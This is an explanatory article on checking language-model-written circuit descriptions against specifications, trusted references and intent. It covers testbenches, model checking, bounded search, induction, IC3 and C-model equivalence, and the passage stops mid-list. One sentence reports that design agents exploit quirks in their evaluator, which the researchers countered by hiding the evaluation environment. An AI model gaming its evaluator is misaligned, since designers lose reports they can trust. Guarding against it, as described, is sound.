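# Checking AI-generated circuits against formal specifications and against what was intended

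## Circuits written by language models and what they are checked against

Hardware verification checks whether a circuit design behaves as it should before manufacture. Engineers write digital circuits as text, in languages that look much like programming languages, and language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude now write that text too. Other programs can check the result, and some can prove mathematically that the circuit agrees with a second text, which may be an older, trusted circuit or a specification in a formal language. Increasingly, a language model writes the specification as well. The proof then shows that two machine-written texts agree, but not that either describes the circuit somebody wanted.

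A fault that reaches silicon can force a team to make the chip again, which is expensive. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people on chip projects, puts verification at roughly half of project time. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) says that only 5% of the respondents who work on custom chips reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. Its author, Harry Foster, warns that the survey does not establish a cause for the drop.

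### How text describes a circuit

The wires of a digital circuit carry 0 or 1. Its registers store values, and the rest of the circuit is logic that computes new values from the stored ones and the inputs. At each tick of a steady clock signal, every register takes the value the logic has computed for it. Registers hold arbitrary values when the power comes on, so a reset signal puts them into a known starting state. A description at register-transfer level, or RTL, lists the registers and gives the rule for each one's next value. Engineers usually write it in Verilog or its extension SystemVerilog.

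Take a two-bit event counter. Somebody asks for it in one line: "count events up to three, then hold; clear returns the count to zero". Two one-bit registers hold the count, from 0 to 3, and there are two inputs, event and clear. Four counts and four combinations of inputs make 16 cases. Apart from reset, which sets the count to 0, the next count in each case is all there is to say about the behaviour:

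| Count now | Neither input | Event only | Clear only | Event and clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, event and clear arrive at the same tick. The people who want this counter want clear to take priority, so the column contains zeros, but their request doesn't specify this. Someone who counts lost network packets and clears the counter every second might prefer 1s throughout the column, so that an event on the clearing tick is still counted, and the same request would fit that choice too. If the last column is left open, 4⁴ = 256 different tables agree with the other twelve cases.

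Here is the intended counter in Verilog (the input is `event_in` because the language reserves the word "event"):

```verilog
module counter (input clk, input reset, input event_in,
                input clear, output reg [1:0] count);
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset)                           count <= 2'd0;
    else if (clear)                      count <= 2'd0;
    else if (event_in && count != 2'd3)  count <= count + 2'd1;
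endmodule
```

At each tick, the first condition that holds decides the next count, and if none holds, the count stays the same. Putting the event condition before the clear condition therefore gives a different circuit. When both inputs are high, counts of 0, 1 and 2 now go up by one. At 3 the event condition fails, so clear takes effect and the count returns to 0. This version is also legal Verilog and looks about as reasonable as the first.

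A synthesis program translates RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections. Physical design tools then place the gates and route the wires. After a last round of checks, the team sends the layout to the factory (tape-out) and tests the chips that come back. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) stresses that verification runs alongside all of these stages and can send a team back to an earlier one at any point.

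### From a written requirement to RTL

A model can answer a request like the one for the counter in a single reply. For harder requests, developers wrap the model in an agent, a program that lets the model run tools and act on the results. ACE-RTL, a typical agent described by NVIDIA, has three parts. The generator writes the RTL, which a simulator then runs. The reflector reads the failures, looks for likely causes and suggests a fix. The coordinator decides which parts of this history the generator receives on its next attempt, so that it doesn't keep repeating a mistake.

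The loop makes a large difference. In one of NVIDIA's own comparisons, its Nemotron 3 Ultra model passed 65.7% of problems alone and all of them inside the agent. The combination averaged 97.1% over nine categories of CVDP, a benchmark of fairly realistic hardware tasks. Results also depend on the kind of problem, as smaller systems show. *Kolpona* (2026), built on a 27-billion-parameter model, scored 94.9% on VerilogEval v2, an older benchmark of short exercises, but solved only 46 of the 78 CVDP problems that ask for RTL from a written specification. RTL that passes these benchmarks has passed their tests but has not been proved correct.

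By late 2026, agents had moved well beyond exercises to designing processors. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports an agent that took a processor from a 219-word requirements document to a finished layout in 12 hours. In *From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on BOOM, an open-source processor core that people had developed for more than a decade. In under a month, with no human in the loop, the agents produced a core that ran a standard set of programs 2.34 times as fast but took up a third more chip area. Designing the loop itself took the researchers many months. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes a project with more human involvement, in which a person set the goals and approved the work while agents wrote and modified the RTL of a processor that can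 start three instructions at once.

Commercial chips are harder to judge from outside. OpenAI (2026) says its models sped up parts of the design of Jalapeño, its first chip for running language models, and that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's labs, count about 16 months from the first hiring for the team, but neither figure separates the models' contribution from the rest of the work.

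Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which dominate the market for chip design software, all announced agents in 2026. Siemens has one that writes RTL from descriptions in ordinary language. In March Synopsys (2026) presented a workflow that writes RTL from natural language and formal specifications, then generates and runs testbenches for it. The company claimed a productivity gain of two times, and up to five in selected cases. In July Synopsys (2026) claimed "up to 50X" for a fully autonomous verification agent. A footnote defines the baseline only vaguely, as "traditional verification workflows" without the company's own agent. In June Cadence (2026) announced "Level-5 autonomy" and said that a five-week verification loop at NVIDIA would shrink to less than a day.

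No common standard defines these levels. Cadence defines the top level as taking a design from specification through verification with minimal human intervention. In Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026), a Cadence director called the June demonstration "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and placed most of the technology at an advanced Level 4. Siemens doesn't use numbered levels. Siemens (2026) calls its agents "self-verifying", meaning that they keep checking their decisions against conventional design tools. Tom's Hardware collected the speed claims and found that they all came from the vendors or their customers and used differing baselines, so they are best read as advertising with some engineering behind it.

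It is also uncertain how many teams rely on such tools. In the same survey of 604 people, 82.8% reported using AI or machine learning in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% called it broadly integrated. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) notes that the definition was broad enough to include older optimisation methods, so the larger figure is little guide to the use of language models. Respondents named trust among the main obstacles, and there is some reason for distrust. ETN's *Tekoäly tuli piirisuunnitteluun kuin tilauksesta* reported that Lee Harrison, a Siemens manager, told a Finnish trade audience that the company had already seen projects in which AI itself caused errors.

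### Five things, and who can compare them

Between a wish and a working chip stand several objects that people easily run together when they call a circuit "correct". In order:

1. **Intent** is the behaviour that the people who want the circuit would accept, whether or not anyone has written it down. For the counter it is the table above, including the last column.
2. **The written requirement** is the description in ordinary language. Here it is one line; for a commercial processor it can be a very long document.
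3. **A formal specification** states allowed behaviour in a language with exact meaning. It often consists of assertions, each of which gives one property of the circuit. `clear |=> count == 0`, checked at every clock tick, is an assertion about the counter: whenever clear is high, the count is zero one tick later.
4. **The RTL** is the circuit description, such as the Verilog module above.
5. **The manufactured chip** is the piece of silicon.

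Not every project has all five. Many teams go from the written requirement straight to RTL, and the formal specification, if there is one, may cover only a few properties.

A program can compare two of these things when both have an exact meaning. A model checker compares a formal specification with RTL. It proves that an assertion holds in every state the circuit can reach, or produces a sequence of inputs on which the assertion fails. Equivalence checking compares RTL with the netlist that synthesis produces, and a program can also compare the netlist with the layout. The behaviour of a physical chip has to be measured, so test equipment applies inputs to the silicon and records the outputs. This comparison is also automatic, but it covers only a sample of the chip's behaviour.

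Programs can also compare RTL with other RTL that serves as a trusted reference. A trusted reference is a circuit or program that somebody made independently and whose behaviour people accept as correct. *GRADE-RTL* (2026) uses one for every problem in its benchmark. After earlier checks, an equivalence checker built on the open-source tool Yosys compares the generated RTL with the reference design.

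Comparisons that involve intent or the written requirement need human judgement, because ordinary language has no exact meaning for a proof to start from, and intent may not be written down. A language model can read the request for the counter and give an opinion on whether the Verilog fits. That opinion may be good, but it rests on one interpretation of the request. Autoformalisation, in which a language model translates the written requirement into a formal specification, also relies on one interpretation. For example, the assertion above specifies what happens when event and clear are simultaneous, but the request does not, so the person or model that wrote the assertion had to choose.

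Xu, Li and Schlichtmann (2026) point out in *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* that ambiguities and small errors in a specification spread through the later steps and surface as low-level symptoms that engineers struggle to trace back. Zheng and colleagues make the related point that assertions, tests and even proofs can pass every available check without capturing what the designers intended.

### Why simulation only samples

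Most checking of RTL is still simulation. A simulator computes, tick by tick, what the circuit does on given inputs. A testbench is the program that supplies the inputs, records the outputs and compares them with expected values.

A plausible testbench for the counter resets it, sends four events, waits one tick and then clears. The expected counts are 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 0. Those six ticks exercise only six of the 16 cases, but they run every line of the Verilog, so line coverage is 100%. The version with the two conditions in the wrong order also passes, because event and clear never arrive together. Adding that case at the end, when the counter is full, wouldn't help, because at 3 both versions return to 0. Only a test at 0, 1 or 2 can distinguish them. Even then, the expected value has to be right, and it comes from somebody's reading of the request. If one model wrote both the RTL and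 the testbench, both may contain the same misreading.

Testing all 16 cases of a counter is easy. But a small circuit with 100 one-bit registers and 32 input wires has up to 2¹³² cases, or about 5 × 10³⁹, and a simulator running a billion cases per second would need more than 10²³ years to test them all. Many of the register states may be unreachable, but excluding them would hardly make exhaustive testing practical. Engineers therefore choose some inputs by hand, draw others at random and use coverage measurements to look for gaps. Zheng and colleagues note that no single coverage metric can establish that testing is complete.

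Machine-generated tests can be quite limited. The testbench generator in *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) includes one model-written sequence of 8 to 15 clock cycles and one pseudo-random run, which lasts 200 cycles for circuits with registers and 80 for those without. The resulting testbench serves as a first filter before the benchmark's official tests. Human-written testbenches also vary in thoroughness. *VeriBugBench* (2026), which builds debugging exercises from existing hardware projects, found that some of the projects' testbenches exercised only normal transactions or repeatedly applied a narrow pattern of inputs.

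Faults that testing misses typically appear only when several conditions coincide. *An Agentic Python Framework for LLM-Driven UVM Testbench Synthesis* (2026) reports a fault in a bridge between two on-chip buses. The bridge sometimes repeated a finished transfer, but only in single-transfer mode, when requests followed each other without a pause and the receiving side had made the bridge wait for at least one cycle. A hand-written testbench missed the fault. So did one from an established generator, which checked each bus separately and did not compare the number of transfers on the two. The model-written testbench caught it because its plan listed back-to-back transfers with waiting as a required case.

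The length of a test also matters. Itoh and Kadomoto tried a change to their processor that looked like an improvement over 10 iterations of a benchmark program. Over 8,000 iterations, the modified core needed 9.98% more clock cycles than the old one. The slowdown began at iteration 238, when part of the prediction logic entered a state it could not leave. The answers stayed correct in this case, but a functional fault can also appear only after a long run.

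Cui and colleagues tested their processor much more extensively. During the search, each candidate had to pass short unit tests and run 128 excerpts from real programs, each 30 million instructions long, in an environment that the agents could neither see nor change. The researchers warn that agents otherwise exploit quirks in the evaluator. The final design then ran the full programs, which total more than 30 trillion instructions. This is strong evidence that the processor works for those programs on those inputs, but it could still have a fault that only a different sequence of instructions would trigger.

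## How model checkers and equivalence tools reach a verdict

Formal tools translate the circuit into logical formulas and use a solver to answer questions about all input sequences, such as whether any of them makes an assertion fail, whereas simulation tests only a sample. "Formal verification" can refer to several such checks, some of which cover only the first few clock cycles after reset.

### A circuit as a transition system

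The formulas describe what theorists call a transition system. Seufert and Scholl (2026), in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, define a circuit by six items: its state variables (one for each one-bit register), its inputs, its outputs, a next-state function for every state variable, an output function for every output, and the initial values. In the event counter, the state variables are the high and low bits of the count, b₁ and b₀. The inputs are event (e) and clear (c), both bits start at 0, and the outputs are the two bits themselves. The next-state functions are:

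```
b₁' = ¬c ∧ (b₁ ∨ (b₀ ∧ e))
b₀' = ¬c ∧ ((b₀ ⊕ e) ∨ (b₁ ∧ b₀))
```

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", and ⊕ "exactly one of the two". These two lines contain the same information as the table of 16 cases. They omit reset because the initial state now replaces it.

A state is reachable if some sequence of inputs leads to it from the initial state. All four states of the counter are reachable, but in larger circuits many combinations of register values never occur, which causes many of the problems described below.

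Properties come in two kinds. A safety property, such as "clear is always followed by a count of zero", requires that something bad never happens, and a finite run is enough to refute it. A liveness property, such as "the counter eventually becomes full", requires that something good eventually happens. No finite run can refute it, since the good thing might still come later. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues explain in *Bounded Model Checking* (2003) that the counterexample is a run that enters a loop and stays there. The counter fails this liveness property because it can remain at 0 forever if no event arrives. A requirement with a deadline, such as "every request is answered within three cycles", is a safety property because three cycles without an answer are enough to refute it.

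An assertion such as `clear |=> count == 0` spans two ticks. A tool can add a register that records whether `clear` was high one tick ago, so that the assertion becomes a condition on single states. According to Biere and colleagues, most safety properties that engineers use in practice reduce to this form.

### Equivalence as a question for a solver

Combinational circuits have no registers, so their outputs depend only on their present inputs. To compare two of them, a tool connects both to the same inputs, compares each pair of corresponding outputs, and combines the results into a single output that is 1 whenever any pair differs. The combined circuit is called a miter. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, then searches for a counterexample, which is an input that makes the miter's output 1. If the solver proves that none exists, the two circuits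 agree on every input.

The counter's next-state logic is combinational if the tool treats the stored count as two more inputs. A miter can then compare the intended version with the faulty one from the previous section, in which the event condition comes before the clear condition. The four input bits have 16 possible assignments, and the miter outputs 1 on three of them: counts of 0, 1 and 2 with event and clear both high. The solver needs to return only one of these to show that the two versions differ.

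A program could try every assignment when there are only 16, but SAT solvers become useful when there are hundreds of variables. A modern solver picks a value for one variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the reason as a new clause (a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold), which lets it skip all the other assignments that would fail for the same reason. In an example from the Yosys documentation, YosysHQ compares a small design before and after a mapping step. The comparison becomes a SAT problem with 945 variables and 2,505 clauses, and the solver finds no assignment that makes the two versions differ.

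Treating registers as inputs works when the two designs have matching registers, as RTL and its netlist often do. If the initial values, the outputs and all the next-state functions match, the circuits behave identically. They can also behave identically when the outputs or next-state functions differ, if the differences occur only in states that neither circuit ever reaches. Sometimes the registers don't correspond at all. KiranKumar, Gupta and Bindumadhava (2014), in *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence*, describe such cases from graphics designs at Intel, where engineers moved logic between pipeline stages to meet timing, added or removed stages, and switched off clocks to save power.

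Such designs need sequential equivalence checking. The miter now contains both circuits with all their registers, so its state combines the states of both circuits. Both receive the same inputs at every tick, and they are equivalent if the miter's output stays at 0 under every input sequence. This is a safety property of one larger transition system, so any method for model checking safety properties can also decide equivalence. With suitable tools, one of the circuits can even be replaced by a C program.

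Sequential equivalence is harder to check than combinational equivalence. Seufert and Scholl point out that the combinational problem is coNP-complete, while the general sequential problem is PSPACE-complete, which complexity theorists believe is harder. One input is enough to expose a combinational difference, but the shortest input sequence that exposes a sequential difference can be exponentially long in the number of registers.

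If one version of a design has a longer pipeline, the engineer has to specify the delay of each version so that the tool compares the right outputs. KiranKumar and colleagues also found that a design containing registers without a reset could fail a comparison with itself, because the tool allowed the two copies to start with different values in those registers.

### Searching to a fixed depth

Suppose that a model writes the counter but leaves out the condition `count != 2'd3`. Two-bit addition then wraps around, so that an event at 3 takes the count to 0. To look for the difference, a tool can use bounded model checking, which asks whether the miter can reach a disagreement within k ticks of the initial state. The tool makes k copies of the transition relation T, which is true of two states when the second can follow the first, and joins them into a single formula:

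```
I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀,s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁,sₖ) ∧ (D(s₀) ∨ … ∨ D(sₖ))
```

I(s₀) requires the run to start in the initial state, and D is true of a state in which the outputs disagree. With k = 3 the formula has no solution, because three events take both counters to 3 and no further. With k = 4 there is exactly one solution among the 256 possible input sequences: an event at every tick and no clear. The intended counter holds at 3 and the other goes to 0. The solver returns the sequence, and an engineer can replay it in a simulator. (A tool that counts the initial state as the first cycle would need a depth setting of five.)

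*Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, by Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, proposed bounded model checking in 1999 as an alternative to binary decision diagrams, which represent whole sets of states compactly but can grow until they exhaust the computer's memory. By 2003, according to Biere and colleagues, most of the relevant companies had adopted bounded model checking alongside the older technique. It worked better than the older technique at limited depths, typically no more than 60 to 80 cycles at the time.

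A 32-bit version of the counter shows the weakness. The intended circuit holds at 2³² − 1, so the wrapping circuit first differs from it after 4,294,967,296 events. Finding that difference would require a formula with more than four billion copies of the circuit, which is infeasible. Searches to depth 80 and even 80,000 find nothing, just as they would if the circuit were correct.

Designs like this occur in practice. ZipCPU (2019), a blog on digital design, discusses a memory controller that spends its first 20,000 steps in reset. A shorter bounded search would examine only the reset. The blog proposes either using induction or making the reset length adjustable and checking a version with a three-cycle reset. The shorter version is much easier to check, but the result applies to a circuit that nobody intends to build, so someone still has to argue that the reset length makes no difference.

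A bounded search that finds no mismatch is a full proof if it goes deep enough to visit every reachable state. That depth is called the reachability diameter. When the intended two-bit counter is paired with a correct rewrite, the miter has four reachable states, all within three ticks, so an unsuccessful search to depth three is a proof. When it is paired with the wrapping counter, the miter has seven reachable states, and the farthest takes six ticks to reach. Neither search finds a mismatch by depth three, and only the diameter shows which one is a proof. Computing the diameter is hard for realistic designs. Biere and colleagues describe a substitute that SAT solvers can handle, the length of the longest run without a repeated state, but this may be far larger than the diameter.

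### Induction and the states a circuit never reaches

Induction proves a property for runs of any length without following them from the start. The base case checks that the property holds in the initial state. The induction step checks that, from any state where the property holds, every possible input leads to a state where it still holds.

*Verifying Reachability Properties with k-induction* (2026), a set of lecture slides from TU Graz, gives the example of a program that repeatedly counts from 0 up to n and then returns to 0. The task is to prove that the count never exceeds n. Following the program through all its states takes longer as n grows. Induction proves the property in one step for any n, because a count of n returns to 0 and a smaller count goes up by one, to n at most.

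Two correct 32-bit event counters are easy to compare if the comparison covers the whole count, even though each counter has over four billion states. This is because equal counts and equal inputs always produce equal next counts.

The induction step becomes difficult when the property reveals little about the state. Take the two-bit binary counter and a version with a different encoding. The new version is one-hot, meaning that it has four registers of which exactly one is 1 in normal operation. It represents the counts 0 to 3 as 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000:

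```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset || clear)            hot <= 4'b0001;
  else if (event_in && !hot[3])  hot <= hot << 1;
```

Suppose a binary counter and a one-hot counter each have only one output, "full". The binary counter raises it at a count of 3, and the one-hot counter raises it when its top bit is 1. The circuits are equivalent, but the induction step fails because it considers every pair of states in which the outputs agree, including pairs that never occur. In one of these pairs, the binary counter holds 2 while the one-hot counter holds 0010, its code for 1. Neither is full, so the outputs agree. After one more event, the binary counter is full and the one-hot counter isn't, so the outputs differ.

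A natural remedy is k-induction, in which the tool assumes that the property has held for k consecutive states and then tries to prove it for the next one. The base case must then cover the first k states. This helps in many circuits, but here it fails for every k. Without events or clears, the two counters can stay at 2 and 0010 for any number of ticks with matching outputs, and then diverge at the next event.

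Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck avoid the problem in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* by requiring all the states in the run to be different. The counters can then no longer idle, so k = 4 is enough. The longest remaining bad run begins with a binary count of 0 and a one-hot register of 0000, and its outputs diverge after three events. With this restriction, k-induction eventually succeeds for every true safety property of a finite circuit. But the required k can be very large. For a pair of counters that run up to 1,000, it would be 1,001, and the formula would need about half a million conditions to keep the states distinct. Sheeran and colleagues found that most of their examples needed relatively low depths.

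The other remedy is to prove something stronger. The two counters always hold the same count in different encodings: 0 goes with 0001, 1 with 0010, 2 with 0100 and 3 with 1000. Of the 64 possible pairs of states, 32 agree on "full", but only these four satisfy the stronger statement. A tool can check three things about it:

1. It holds in the initial state.
2. Whenever it holds, the "full" outputs agree.
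3. If it holds now, it holds after the next tick, whatever the inputs.

A statement that passes all three checks is an inductive invariant, and it proves the equivalence by ordinary one-step induction. ZipCPU (2020) works through a similar exercise with two shift registers, and its preferred solution is to assert that all bits of the two registers are consistent.

Engineers often write such statements by hand as helper assertions. In *Generative AI Augmented Induction-based Formal Verification* (2024), a generative model writes them. This is fairly safe as long as the tool proves each helper before relying on it. Seufert and Scholl likewise note that their method can use suspected invariants from any source. A bad guess fails one of the checks and wastes some time, but it cannot make a false property provable.

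Yosys splits equivalence checking across several commands. `equiv_make` joins two versions of a module and pairs up their corresponding signals. For state machines with different encodings, it accepts a file that describes how the encodings correspond. `equiv_simple` tries to prove each pair equal with a direct SAT query, by default over a single time step. `equiv_induct` uses induction over up to four steps by default. `equiv_status` reports which pairs remain unproved, and `equiv_opt` runs an optimisation step and then a whole equivalence check to confirm that the step preserved the circuit's behaviour.

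The meaning of a Yosys equivalence proof depends on which command produced it. YosysHQ's *Equivalence checking* warns that `equiv_induct` uses a "weak definition" of equivalence: once the circuits have produced equal outputs for N cycles, they will not diverge. This is an induction step without a base case. Two copies of a counter with no reset, one starting at 0 and the other at 1, meet this definition even though their outputs differ from the first cycle, because if their counts ever agreed, they would agree from then on. YosysHQ suggests also running simulation to gain confidence that the circuits start with matching outputs.

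### How IC3 searches for an invariant

The invariant is easy to guess for two small counters but not for a processor, and modern model checkers search for one automatically. The best-known algorithm is IC3, which Bradley (2011) introduced in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*. Een, Mishchenko and Brayton presented a simpler and faster version in *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability*, and many tools use their name for it, PDR.

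IC3 maintains a series of sets of states, F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. F₀ contains just the initial states. Each later set Fᵢ contains every state that the circuit can reach within i ticks, and usually many that it can't. The algorithm gradually removes unreachable states from these sets:

1. It looks in the newest set for a state from which one tick can lead to a violation.
2. If it finds one, it asks whether any state in the preceding set leads to that dangerous state. If so, it examines the predecessor in the same way, and works backwards. A chain that arrives at an initial state is a real counterexample.
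3. If there is no predecessor, the dangerous state is unreachable within that number of ticks. IC3 then drops as many details of the state as it can while the argument still works, and so excludes a whole family of states with one clause.
4. When the newest set contains no more dangerous states, IC3 adds another set and carries forward all the clauses that still hold there.
5. If two neighbouring sets become identical, the search is over. That set contains the initial states, no transition leaves it, and it contains no violation, so it is an inductive invariant.

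On the pair of counters, IC3 might start with the troublesome state from before, binary 2 with one-hot 0010. Apart from idling, the only way into it is an event at binary 1 with one-hot 0001. Only idling leads into that earlier state, because a shift always puts a 0 in the lowest one-hot position and a clear would have set the binary count to 0. IC3 can therefore exclude it, along with every other state in which the low binary bit and the lowest one-hot bit are both 1. This takes a single clause and removes 16 of the 64 pairs. With that clause in place, IC3 can also forbid a binary count of 2 whenever the second one-hot bit is 1. A few more clauses, including one that requires at least one one-hot bit to be 1, complete the invariant.

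Some clauses can only be proved together. In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley gives the example of two numbers, x and y, that both start at 1 and are both replaced by their sum at every step. Proving that x never becomes negative requires knowing that y stays positive, and vice versa, so the two facts are inductive only together. This is partly why IC3 carries clauses forward in groups.

Bradley reports that on a non-trivial problem, the original IC3 program typically ran tens of thousands of SAT queries and produced hundreds or thousands of intermediate clauses. Each query contains only one copy of the transition relation, so it is easy compared with a deep bounded search. Bounded model checking still often finds bugs sooner, but Bradley says that in industry experience, IC3 can find deep bugs that other formal methods miss.

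Equivalence checkers can also exploit the similarity between the two designs. Many of them simulate both circuits, note which internal signals always seem to agree, and try to prove those agreements before checking the outputs. Seufert and Scholl built this idea into IC3 and tested it on open designs after retiming, which moves registers across logic, and further restructuring. Their program did much better than the general model checker that had won the latest hardware model checking competition. In the same experiments, k-induction never solved an entire equivalence problem.

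### Proved, refuted, bounded or undetermined

A run of one of these tools can end in four ways.

| Verdict | What the tool has established | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | No reachable state violates the property, however long the circuit runs | The binary and one-hot counters agree on "full", by way of the invariant |
| Refuted | A specific input sequence leads from the initial state to a violation | Four events in a row expose the wrapping two-bit counter |
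| Proved to a bound | No violation occurs within k ticks of the initial state | The wrapping 32-bit counter, at depth 80 |
| Undetermined | The tool has neither a proof nor a violation that starts from the initial state | The binary and one-hot counters under plain k-induction |

Tool messages don't always distinguish between different kinds of result. "No counterexample found" may describe a full proof or a bounded search. In the open-source tool SymbiYosys, "FAIL" also has two meanings. YosysHQ's *Unexpected behaviour FAQs* explains that a failure in the base case is a real violation that starts from reset, while a failure in the induction step means only that the tool could not complete the proof. An induction failure also produces a trace, but it may start in a state that the circuit never enters.

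Such a trace can still point to a real fault. Suppose a tool applies induction to the wrapping 32-bit counter and the intended one. The step fails, and in the trace both counters start full and one drops to 0 at the next event. The formal verdict is undetermined, as it is for the binary and one-hot pair, but here the starting state is reachable after about 4.3 billion events. An engineer who looks at the trace would see this at once, but might miss it after growing used to dismissing induction failures as spurious.

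Some verdicts are also easier to check than others. A simulator can confirm a refutation by replaying the inputs, but accepting a proof usually requires trusting the tool. Seufert and Scholl observe that common equivalence checkers restructure the circuits internally and combine several engines in error-prone ways that are hard to certify. Their own program outputs the invariant as a certificate, so an independent program can repeat the three checks.

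Even a certified proof applies only to the property as written. Biere and colleagues noted in 2003 that nobody can be sure a specification captures what its writer meant.

### Assumptions about the inputs

All four verdicts depend on which inputs the tool allows. By default it allows every input sequence, including some that the circuit's real surroundings would never produce, and this often causes false alarms. Engineers therefore add assumptions, for instance that a request stays high until the circuit has answered it.

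An assumption can reverse a verdict. The intended counter and the version with the two conditions in the wrong order differ only when event and clear are high together. Without assumptions, a tool refutes their equivalence with a one-tick run. If someone adds the assumption that event and clear are never high together, the tool proves the two circuits equivalent for runs of any length. That proof is valid, but it is useful only if the circuit driving these inputs never raises both signals together, because the assumption excludes the only cases in which the two counters differ.

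KiranKumar and colleagues recommend restricting inputs to valid ones, arguing that comparing behaviour on invalid inputs adds complexity but little value. This is sensible when something else guarantees valid inputs. For example, a team can turn the assumption into an assertion about the neighbouring circuit and prove it there. Otherwise, the result depends on an unproved assumption. Contradictory assumptions are worse because they rule out every possible run, so every property holds vacuously.

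The tool's settings also matter. In Yosys, `equiv_simple` and `equiv_induct` use the assumptions written in a design when the user adds `-set-assumes`. The choice of initial state is also an assumption, so a proof that starts from the reset state does not cover a chip that runs without a reset after power-on.

### Circuits that defeat the tools

A circuit with n one-bit registers has 2ⁿ possible states, so each added register doubles the number. This growth is called the state explosion problem. Biere and colleagues recount that the first model checkers, in the early 1980s, listed states one by one and could handle a few million. Decision diagrams raised the limit to 10²⁰ states and beyond, but tools that used them still worked poorly on circuits with more than a few hundred registers.

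The number of states alone is a poor guide to difficulty, as the easy proof for two 32-bit counters shows. Circuits are hard to verify when something important happens only after a very long run, or when the invariant has to describe a complicated relation between many registers. KiranKumar and colleagues name counters, queues and memories as typical obstacles. Error-correcting circuits that process data over many cycles are similarly difficult. In *Pragmatic Formal Verification of Sequential Error Detection and Correction Codes* (2024), a few properties, including the correction of four-bit errors, remained unproved even after several simplifications, so the engineers turned to k-induction. Equivalence checking also has to handle two designs at once. Zheng and colleagues still list state explosion among the main limits of formal methods in late 2026.

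Engineers get around these limits by dividing the problem. They may prove large blocks equivalent one at a time, then compare the full designs with those blocks treated as black boxes, whose outputs can take any value. KiranKumar and colleagues warn that a black box may hide the logic that has changed. Engineers can also split the inputs into cases, or replace a large memory with a simpler model.

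Another option is to reuse an earlier proof. Intel's suite of formal proofs for arithmetic operations took three to five days to run on ten machines. The team began comparing each new version of the design with the version it had already proved, one group of operations at a time, and the whole comparison took under an hour on one machine. However, the new result depends on the old proof and would carry over any mistake in the old specification.

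### Proofs that people guide

Model checkers and equivalence tools search for a proof automatically and may run out of time or memory. With interactive theorem provers such as Lean and ACL2, a person, or increasingly a language model, states the theorem and supplies the main ideas, often as a series of lemmas, and the prover checks that every step follows. One theorem can cover counters of every width, whereas a model checker would have to examine each width separately.

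The arguments are often the same. Libre-Chip's examples for the prover Rocq include a circuit with a hidden register behind its output. One-step induction fails on this circuit because of unreachable states, but two-step induction succeeds. *täkōFormal* (2026) gives a larger, machine-checked proof about täkō, a memory system that software can program. It proves that a model of the hardware obeys the stated rules on memory behaviour for every possible program. The proof works by induction, and finding the invariant was again a key challenge.

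## Checking against a reference that people already trust

All of these tools need something to compare a circuit with, and the best choice is usually a reference that people made before the model wrote anything. Suppose a team has used an event counter for years and now asks a model, in one line, for a smaller version. The old Verilog defines what happens when the event and clear signals arrive together, so nobody has to work that out from the request. If the model misreads the request, the tool returns a counterexample. The reference may also contain mistakes, but they don't come from the model.

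For arithmetic circuits, the reference is often a C program. *FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that chip architects commonly write such programs to specify what a circuit should compute, and that Synopsys and Cadence sell tools that can prove RTL equivalent to them. Earlier work on generating RTL with language models mostly ignored this resource.

### Comparing a C program with a circuit

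A C program has no clock, whereas a circuit that does the same job, such as multiplying two numbers, may need several clock cycles. Transactional equivalence checking therefore compares one whole operation at a time. The program and the circuit receive the same inputs, the circuit runs for a set number of cycles, and the tool then compares the results.

Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues (2016), in *Equivalence Checking a Floating-point Unit against a High-level C Model*, describe how the academic tool HW-CBMC does this. It synthesises the Verilog into a netlist and rewrites the C program so that every assignment creates a new variable, which turns the program into a set of equations. It then joins the two into one formula for a solver. A short piece of C called a harness defines the comparison. For an 8-bit multiplier that needs three cycles, a simplified harness might look like this:

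```c
unsigned char a = nondet_uchar(), b = nondet_uchar();
mul.a = a;  mul.b = b;
set_inputs();
next_timeframe();  next_timeframe();  next_timeframe();
assert(mul.product == multiply(a, b));
```

The first line lets `a` and `b` take any value, so the tool considers all 65,536 pairs together. The next two lines put the same values on the circuit's inputs. Three ticks later, the last line compares the circuit's output with the result of the C function.

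Mukherjee and colleagues tried the tool on part of a floating-point unit from an ARM graphics processor, with ARM's own C model as the reference. Single-precision addition passed in 41 seconds, although it has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of inputs. The minimum and maximum operations failed when both inputs were NaN ("not a number", a code for invalid results). A testbench could easily omit that combination.

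A transactional proof covers only the operations that the harness runs. Suppose the multiplier adds up partial results in a register that only a reset clears. After a reset, 3 × 5 correctly gives 15, but if 2 × 2 comes next, the circuit outputs 19. A harness that starts from reset and runs a single multiplication would prove this circuit equivalent to the C function. To expose the fault, it would have to run two multiplications in a row or let the register start with any value.

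### Generating a circuit function by function

Li and colleagues built this kind of check into a system that writes RTL. FormalRTL receives a C reference model and a written specification, and proceeds as follows:

1. A C compiler works out which functions depend on which others. Each function becomes a separate task, together with the constants and type definitions it needs. A language model rewrites the overall specification into a shorter one for each function.
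2. Starting with the functions that call no others, a language model writes an RTL module and a harness for each one. Functions further up can use the modules that have already passed.
3. HW-CBMC compares the module with the C function.
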